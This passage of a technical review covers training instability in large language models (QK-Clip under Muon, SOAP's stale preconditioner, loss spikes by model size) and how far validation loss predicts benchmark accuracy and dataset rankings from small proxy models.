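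Many versions of QK-norm multiply the normalised vectors by learned scale factors, which can themselves grow. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, reports that these factors kept growing in longer runs and larger models while the training loss stayed nearly constant, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the growth. The developers removed the factors.

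### Attention scores under Muon

Moonshot could not use QK-norm in Kimi K2 because the model's attention stores compressed keys to save memory during inference and never rebuilds the full keys that QK-norm would have to normalise.

Attention scores grew larger as Moonshot scaled up training with the Muon optimiser. kexue.fm's *QK-Clip*, a post by the method's developer, reports that the largest score in Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, in which scores passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Above 100 billion parameters, the growth became an obstacle to further scaling. Lowering the learning rate or strengthening weight decay for the query and key matrices did not solve the problem. Capping the scores limited the values that reached the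 softmax, but the underlying query-key products kept growing.

MuonClip, the optimiser Moonshot adopted, adds a correction called QK-Clip after each Muon update. QK-Clip records the largest score S in each attention head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies both the head's query matrix and its key matrix by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 144, each matrix is multiplied by 10/12, and the largest score on the same inputs falls to 144 × (10/12)² = 100. All heads share one part of the keys, so QK-Clip leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full factor τ/S.

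An earlier version shrank the scores of every head in a layer whenever one head exceeded the threshold, even though only a few heads had runaway scores. Multiplying a healthy head's scores by 0.99 at each of 500 steps would reduce them to less than 1 per cent of their original size.

In Kimi K2's run, some heads' scores exceeded the threshold of 100 after about 7,000 steps. By about 70,000 steps all the scores had fallen below it, and the correction was no longer applied. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In small models, even a threshold of 30 made no substantial difference to performance, which is good evidence that the correction is harmless there, but those models would have trained well without it. *Motif 3* uses the same correction, adjusted for an attention design in which several queries share one key.

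The post suggests that Muon is more prone to the problem than Adam because a Muon update has equal strength in every direction, which makes it more likely to strengthen a direction that is already strong in the weights. Each score depends on two weight matrices, so growth in one adds to growth in the other. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with Adam and also has very large scores, so the problem is not limited to Muon.

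The same growth can occur in a small model. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a different way to limit weights, trained a medium-sized NanoGPT model with Muon at a learning rate of 0.2, and the largest singular values of its weight matrices reached 300 to 400. MuonClip partly limited the growth in the query and key matrices but not in the others, while the proposed method kept the singular values of all the matrices below 10. But Kimi K2 trained smoothly with only its query and key matrices clipped, so growth in a small model at a high learning rate does not necessarily mean that a large model will have trouble at its normal rate.

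### SOAP's out-of-date preconditioner

In 2026, NVIDIA found a failure that a standard small experiment would probably have missed. SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates that take a lot of compute to find, so the published code recomputes them only about every ten steps. The code also leaves the current gradient out of this calculation.

*Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) found no significant difference in a nanoGPT model when it varied how often SOAP recomputed the coordinates. But with infrequent recomputation, Khona and colleagues saw gradient norms oscillate early in training, followed by loss spikes, in a dense model with 621 million parameters and 12.5 million tokens per step. The oscillations died out and that model converged, whereas in a dense model with 8 billion parameters they led to divergence.

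Khona and colleagues blame the outdated coordinates. Early in large-batch training, the pattern of the gradients changes quickly. Suppose the gradient has size 1 in one rotated coordinate and 0.01 in another, and the strong direction then turns by 10 degrees before SOAP updates its coordinates. The gradient in the weak coordinate is now about 0.17, which is 17 times its running average. Adam divides by that average, so the next step in the weak coordinate can be far too large. The oversized step changes the gradients again while the coordinates are still out of date.

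The spikes disappeared only when SOAP recomputed the coordinates at every step and included the current gradient in the calculation. Its loss then matched Muon's.

Training became more stable still with a better estimate of L and R, the matrices from which SOAP derives its coordinates. In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the change reduced the spikes and lowered the training loss. SOAP normally averages GGᵀ and GᵀG. The better estimate, taken from the optimiser KL-Shampoo, averages GR⁻¹Gᵀ and GᵀL⁻¹G, apart from constant factors, so each matrix discounts variation that the other already describes. If the gradient is 10,000 times stronger in its strongest direction than in its weakest, the ratio in GGᵀ is the square of that, 100 million, which exceeds the roughly seven digits of 32-bit arithmetic. KL-Shampoo's estimate splits the squared ratio between the two matrices,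 so each has a ratio of 10,000. Khona and colleagues think this makes the coordinates less sensitive to rounding.

The comparison of 621 million with 8 billion parameters does not isolate model size, because the larger model is also wider and the study's standard batch of 25 million tokens was twice the batch of the smaller run. But the warning sign was already visible in the smaller model's gradient norm when the batch was large.

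### Width, depth, batch size and run length

Larger models are not always less stable to train. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Institute of Foundation Models, unrelated to Kimi K2. The developers trained all six with AdamW and counted loss spikes in the same way. A spike begins when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. The rates below come from the published counts, which include spikes in parts of training that the developers later discarded and repeated.

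| Model | Tokens per step | Spikes per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 8 million | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 20 million | 21 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 20 million | 46 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 20 million | 10 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion, about 5 billion active | 20 million | 3 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion, 24 billion active, first phase | 34 million | 127 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 34 million | 45 | 4.6 |

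The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same batches at every step, yet the smaller one's loss spiked nearly five times as often. The largest model was the least stable, but it also had a larger batch, different data and a different normalisation, and repeated attempts at the same stretch of training raised its spike count. Its loss once jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and restarting from a checkpoint just before the jump usually produced another spike at nearly the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point. The gradient norm rose measurably only in the last ten steps before such spikes, so it was of little use as a warning.

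Width matters because normalisation fixes the overall size of a vector but not the size of its individual entries. One entry can be as large as the square root of the width, which is about 23 at width 512 and 78 at the largest model's width of 6,144. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models normalise entries in separate groups to lower this limit. The limit is lower in the 7-billion-parameter model (32) than in the 0.9-billion-parameter one (39), but the larger model spiked more often, so the limit alone does not explain the spikes. Testing at full width takes a lot of compute because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width.

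A small laboratory can test depth separately from width, because a transformer with 60 layers and a width of 256 has only about 47 million parameters outside its embedding and output layers. Wortsman and colleagues found that adding layers made models more sensitive to the learning rate than adding width did. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that loss spikes in a chemistry model never occurred with fewer than 10 layers and became more likely as depth increased.

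Some failures appear only in long training runs. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026), models with about a billion parameters and no position encoding had loss spikes only after tens of billions of tokens, and QK-norm removed them. The learning rate schedule also affects when spikes occur. In *K2-Horizon*, the 0.9-billion-parameter model, whose learning rate decayed throughout, had 91 per cent of its spikes in the first 40 per cent of training. The larger models, which kept the peak rate, had 43 to 67 per cent of their spikes in the same period. A short trial is therefore less informative when the full run will hold the learning rate constant.

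The usual small experiment is too short to test large batches. With 12.5 million tokens per step, a model with 130 million parameters would reach the Chinchilla ratio after about 200 steps. Training it for 1,000 steps would take about five times as much compute as its normal run, but that is still a small amount of compute. Small batches increase the risk of some other failures. Chen and colleagues and the chemistry model's developers both saw failures occur earlier when they reduced the batch size.

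Developers can also find failures that occur early in training, such as SOAP's, by briefly running the full-sized model. A thousand steps of an 8-billion-parameter model at 25 million tokens per step takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which costs roughly $1,500 to $6,700 at the prices Epoch AI assumes. Such a trial would not have reached Marin's spikes at 70,000 steps. Finding those in advance would have required either a much longer run or an early sign that the attention scores were growing.

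## What a lower loss says about abilities and about training data

Optimiser studies rank completed training runs by validation loss, but users care whether a model answers questions correctly or writes working programs. Developers measure such abilities with benchmarks. A lower loss reliably predicts better abilities only under certain conditions, the most important being that the models were trained on the same text.

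### Equal loss on the same text

Loss predicts benchmark scores better than compute does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Their scores follow different curves on most tasks when plotted against training compute, but the scores of different-sized Pythia models fall on a single curve against loss for each of six tasks.

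Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which training choices shift such a curve. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured two losses for each, one on general web text and one on benchmark questions. The second is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer after it has read the question. The two losses follow a formula from *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024):

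L_test = K(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

E_val and E_test are the lowest validation and test losses that a model trained on the given text could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. A change that only makes training more efficient moves a model along the curve, so both losses fall together. A change that alters what the model learns puts it on a new curve, where the same validation loss corresponds to a different test loss.

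Changing the model size, passage length, learning rate, weight decay or shape of the learning rate schedule did not move the curve. Changing the tokeniser or the architecture moved it slightly, and changing the training text moved it a lot. The table compares a Llama-style transformer with 417 million parameters and a model with 421 million parameters that uses Mamba layers instead of attention, each after about 8 billion tokens.

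| Training text | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same source | Average loss on five web-text sets | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 2.90 | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Transformer | 2.75 | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
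| C4 | Transformer | 3.17 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

Two very different architectures trained on the same text reached the same loss and nearly the same test losses. The match was looser on individual tests, such as ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the two FineWeb-Edu models differed by 0.46.

This supports the usual practice in optimiser research of comparing two optimisers on the same text. But the evidence does not cover the optimisers in dispute. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried Adam and AdamW, but analysed only AdamW because most of the Adam runs did not converge. Adjusting AdamW's learning rate is a smaller change than replacing AdamW with Muon, which updates the weights in a different pattern. They also point out that an unusual optimisation method could still shift the curve.

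*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one's loss by training on more data, but that in some regimes it never does, even with unlimited data.

### Why the scores at 1.2 billion parameters did not improve

Among Wen and colleagues' largest models, those trained with Muon and NAdamW had lower losses than the AdamW model but slightly lower average scores on ten benchmarks. The table breaks the averages down by benchmark and adds the number of questions in each benchmark's standard version and the standard error of a single score. The question counts are consistent with the published percentages. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the n questions that the model answers correctly.

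| Test | Questions | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 85.00 | 81.00 | 84.00 | 3.6 |
| WSC273 | 273 | 82.78 | 83.52 | 80.95 | 2.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 41.40 | 40.20 | 39.80 | 2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 43.43 | 43.34 | 43.34 | 1.4 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 64.96 | 64.80 | 67.09 | 1.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.12 | 77.15 | 77.09 | 1.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 74.49 | 73.61 | 73.53 | 0.9 |
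| BoolQ | 3,270 | 68.59 | 68.10 | 68.81 | 0.8 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 67.16 | 67.84 | 67.53 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 67.56 | 67.40 | 67.67 | 0.5 |
| Average of the ten scores | | 67.15 | 66.70 | 66.98 | 0.5 |
| All questions counted equally | 25,991 | 67.36 | 67.32 | 67.53 | 0.3 |

Muon scored higher than AdamW on five tests and lower on the other five. Its average score is 0.17 points lower, but that average weights COPA's 100 questions as heavily as HellaSwag's 10,042. If every question counts equally, Muon is ahead by 0.17 points, or 44 questions out of almost 26,000. Chance could produce either gap.

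The loss gap was also too small to show up in these tests, since Muon's loss was only 0.004 lower than AdamW's. The AdamW model averaged 67 on the ten tests, where random guessing would average about 35. Its loss was 0.78 lower than that of the study's smallest model on its shortest run. Even if that smallest model had only guessed, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points for each 0.1 drop in loss, so a gap of 0.004 would correspond to about 0.2 points. Detecting such a difference reliably would take several hundred thousand questions.

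The scores therefore fit the finding of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because models with nearly equal losses scored nearly the same. They are not evidence that Muon's lower loss fails to carry over to abilities. At smaller sizes, where the gaps in loss were larger, Wen and colleagues found that gains on HellaSwag closely followed gains in loss. By the same rough conversion, Muon's 0.065 lead in loss at 130 million parameters corresponds to almost 3 points on HellaSwag, about six standard errors. NVIDIA's benchmark scores for far larger models do not settle the question either, since switching to 8-bit arithmetic moved some of those scores by more than 3 points.

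### Predicting accuracy from loss

Developers also want to know how much accuracy a given fall in loss will bring. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, and fitted the average error on a set of tasks as

Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here L is the validation loss, ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. The gap between accuracy and its floor of 1 − ε grows by a factor of e^(0.1γ) each time the loss falls by 0.1, so each such fall raises accuracy by more than the last.

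They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the average error of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate. The figures below show how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
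| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

If a model's true error on HellaSwag were 30 per cent, a relative miss of 80 per cent would put the prediction off by 24 points. Averaging lets misses in opposite directions cancel. How well the law predicts the average also depends on the largest model in the fit. Without the model of 1.4 billion parameters, the miss for RedPajama rises from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent. Predicting accuracy therefore needs larger test models than predicting loss does. Gadre and colleagues used about 100 processor-hours to fit their law for loss and about 1,000 for accuracy.

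They also chose the 17 tasks from a pool of 46, keeping those on which a model with 154 million parameters had scored at least 10 points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the other 28, it fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

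Loss may still matter for tasks outside the 39 per cent. A task whose score jumps suddenly still improves, although small models cannot be used to predict when the jump will come. Some of the flat trends also result from how the experiment was set up. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but it did show one in a collection with a wider range. Three of the ten tasks that appeared in both collections behaved differently in the two. One was CommonsenseQA, partly because one version of the test offered fewer answer choices.

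The loss on correct answers behaves more regularly than accuracy, which helps to explain why Mayilvahanan and colleagues found such orderly curves. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.15. If training raises the right answer's probability to 0.14, the loss on that answer falls by ln 1.4, about 0.34, but the model still chooses the wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. One of their Mamba models never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula.

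In an optimiser comparison, a lower loss on the same text therefore makes a higher average score likely, but it is weak evidence about the score on any single task. On a task where accuracy falls as loss improves, the optimiser with the lower loss may produce the lower score.

### When the training text changes

A lower loss does not reliably indicate greater ability when two models learn from different text. In the comparison of transformers and Mamba models above, those trained on The Pile had the lowest average loss on web text, 3.41, but an average test loss of about 4.7. The FineWeb-Edu models had a higher web-text loss, about 3.6, but a much lower test loss of 3.9 to 4.0. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, which probably explains the large gap on MMLU's exam questions. The C4 models were the worst on MMLU and the best on HellaSwag, so the ranking of the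 three datasets depends on the test.

The choice of validation text can also change the ranking. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. The two groups had the same HellaSwag accuracy at the same loss when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed much more accurate at the same loss when they measured it on program code. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models looked better with code. The models and their scores stayed the same, and only the validation text changed.

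An optimiser study avoids this problem because both models learn from the same text, so any validation text is equally familiar to both. Researchers comparing training data have to choose a validation text, which favours the datasets that resemble it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that the gains from each way of selecting training data grow at different rates on different benchmarks.

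### Ranking datasets with small models

Developers use small models to choose training data, usually by training one on each candidate dataset with identical settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that the ranking of the datasets can flip when those settings change slightly. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model separately on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version of DCLM with more of its repeated text removed. Averaged over three seeds, the original had a lower loss and a better average score on five benchmarks at the lower of two similar learning rates. At the slightly higher rate, the version with less repetition did better on both measures.

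Each dataset has its own best learning rate, so comparing datasets at one shared rate favours those the rate suits. Wang and colleagues suspect that DCLM's repeated text works better with a low rate. Developers will tune the settings for the dataset they finally pick, so the small experiment should predict which dataset is best after tuning. Optimiser comparisons have the same problem, as the under-tuned AdamW baselines showed.

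The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A single step of gradient descent shows the reasoning. If g is the gradient on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation text and H the matrix that describes the curvature of the validation loss, the step changes that loss by about

−η(g_val·g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well the training data point towards lower validation loss, and the second is the penalty for curvature. Suppose dataset A has g_val·g = 1.0 and gᵀHg = 4, while dataset B has 0.9 and 1. With η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more (0.0098 against 0.0090), but with η = 0.1, B does (0.085 against 0.080). A tiny learning rate makes the second term negligible, so the ranking depends on the first.

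Wang and colleagues tested the remedy on 23 data recipes. Ten were mixtures of the sources in The Pile, three were well-known web datasets, six varied the quality filtering and four varied the removal of repeated text. They tuned the large models, which had up to one billion parameters, separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 runs. They used rank correlation to compare how the small models and the tuned large models ranked the recipes. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

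The correlation was below 0.75 for all three families of small models at the usual learning rates of 0.0003 to 0.001, but it rose above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. At the usual rates, a developer who chose from the small models' top few recipes could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available, about four times Muon's lead over AdamW at 130 million parameters.

Their theorem is narrower than the experiments. It covers a network with fixed random features, like the one in which Ramani and Jain compared optimisers, and assumes noise-free labels. Under these conditions, a wide enough network, trained for enough steps at a low enough learning rate, ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. The result may not carry over to transformers, which learn their features and train on text that is far from noise-free.

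The theorem also requires the network to come close to its best solution, so the learning rate must be above a minimum, which falls as the run gets longer. Runs at tiny rates probably do not get that close. With AdamW and a rate of 0.000001, the bottom of the recommended range, a weight moves by at most about 0.005 in 5,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the typical size of GPT-2's starting weights. Support for the remedy therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which stop at one billion parameters and cover single-pass training.

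A tiny learning rate would be a poor remedy for optimiser comparisons because it removes much of a better optimiser's lead, which comes from taking large steps where curvature would make another optimiser's loss rise or diverge.

### Predicting reasoning by changing the measure

Accuracy on hard reasoning problems is also difficult to use, because small models score close to zero or to chance. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems drifted downwards as it trained on more text, while larger models improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, still uses the small model but replaces accuracy with a different measure.

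A much stronger model first writes out its reasoning for each benchmark question, which costs less than $10 per benchmark. rBridge then computes the small model's loss on every token of this text. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight based on how confident the stronger model was in that token, so the steps of the argument count for more than formatting. To score better, the small model only has to assign higher probability to good reasoning, without solving the questions itself.

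In the first experiment, Koh and colleagues used models with 3.7 to 98 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets for a target model with 1.2 billion. rBridge ordered up to 80.8 per cent of dataset pairs correctly. The claimed compute saving of at least 100 times comes from this experiment and is relative to other ways of scoring small models, which needed 100 to 733 times as much compute to rank the datasets equally well. It is not a saving over training the target model. The scores come from two fairly easy tests, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder ones are too noisy at this scale.

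The second experiment compared models with 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same dataset, at 15 points in training between 250 billion and 3.75 trillion tokens. Curves fitted to the results predict the large model's accuracy on six benchmarks from the small model's score.

| Measure taken on the 1-billion model | R² for 13 billion | Average miss, points | R² for 32 billion | Average miss, points |
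|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 19.8 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 3.3 |
| Loss on the stronger model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| The same with token weights (rBridge) | 0.87 | 1.4 | 0.83 | 1.5 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the reasoning text, and very little from the weights. The high R² is also easier to reach than it looks, because both models improve as they train on more of the same dataset, so any measure that improves smoothly will track the larger model's progress. The good fit shows that rBridge can predict the gains from further training, but not that it can choose between datasets for a model with 32 billion parameters.

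The third experiment tests that more directly, but with only two datasets and a target model of 7 billion parameters. rBridge correctly predicted which dataset would be better on all five benchmarks, while always choosing the first dataset would have been right on four. The predicted accuracy was within 1.5 points of the actual accuracy on four benchmarks and 9.7 points too high on CommonsenseQA.

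rBridge answers a different question from an optimiser test. It varies the training text, or the amount of it, and looks for a small-model measure that predicts a large model's accuracy. An optimiser test keeps the text fixed and changes the training method, and there ordinary loss already puts two models on a common scale, at least for the methods that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried. A better measure also does nothing about uneven tuning. Koh and colleagues ranked the 25 datasets by the protocol of DataDecide, a public suite of models that were all trained with the same settings, and Wang and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from that suite may be specific to those settings.
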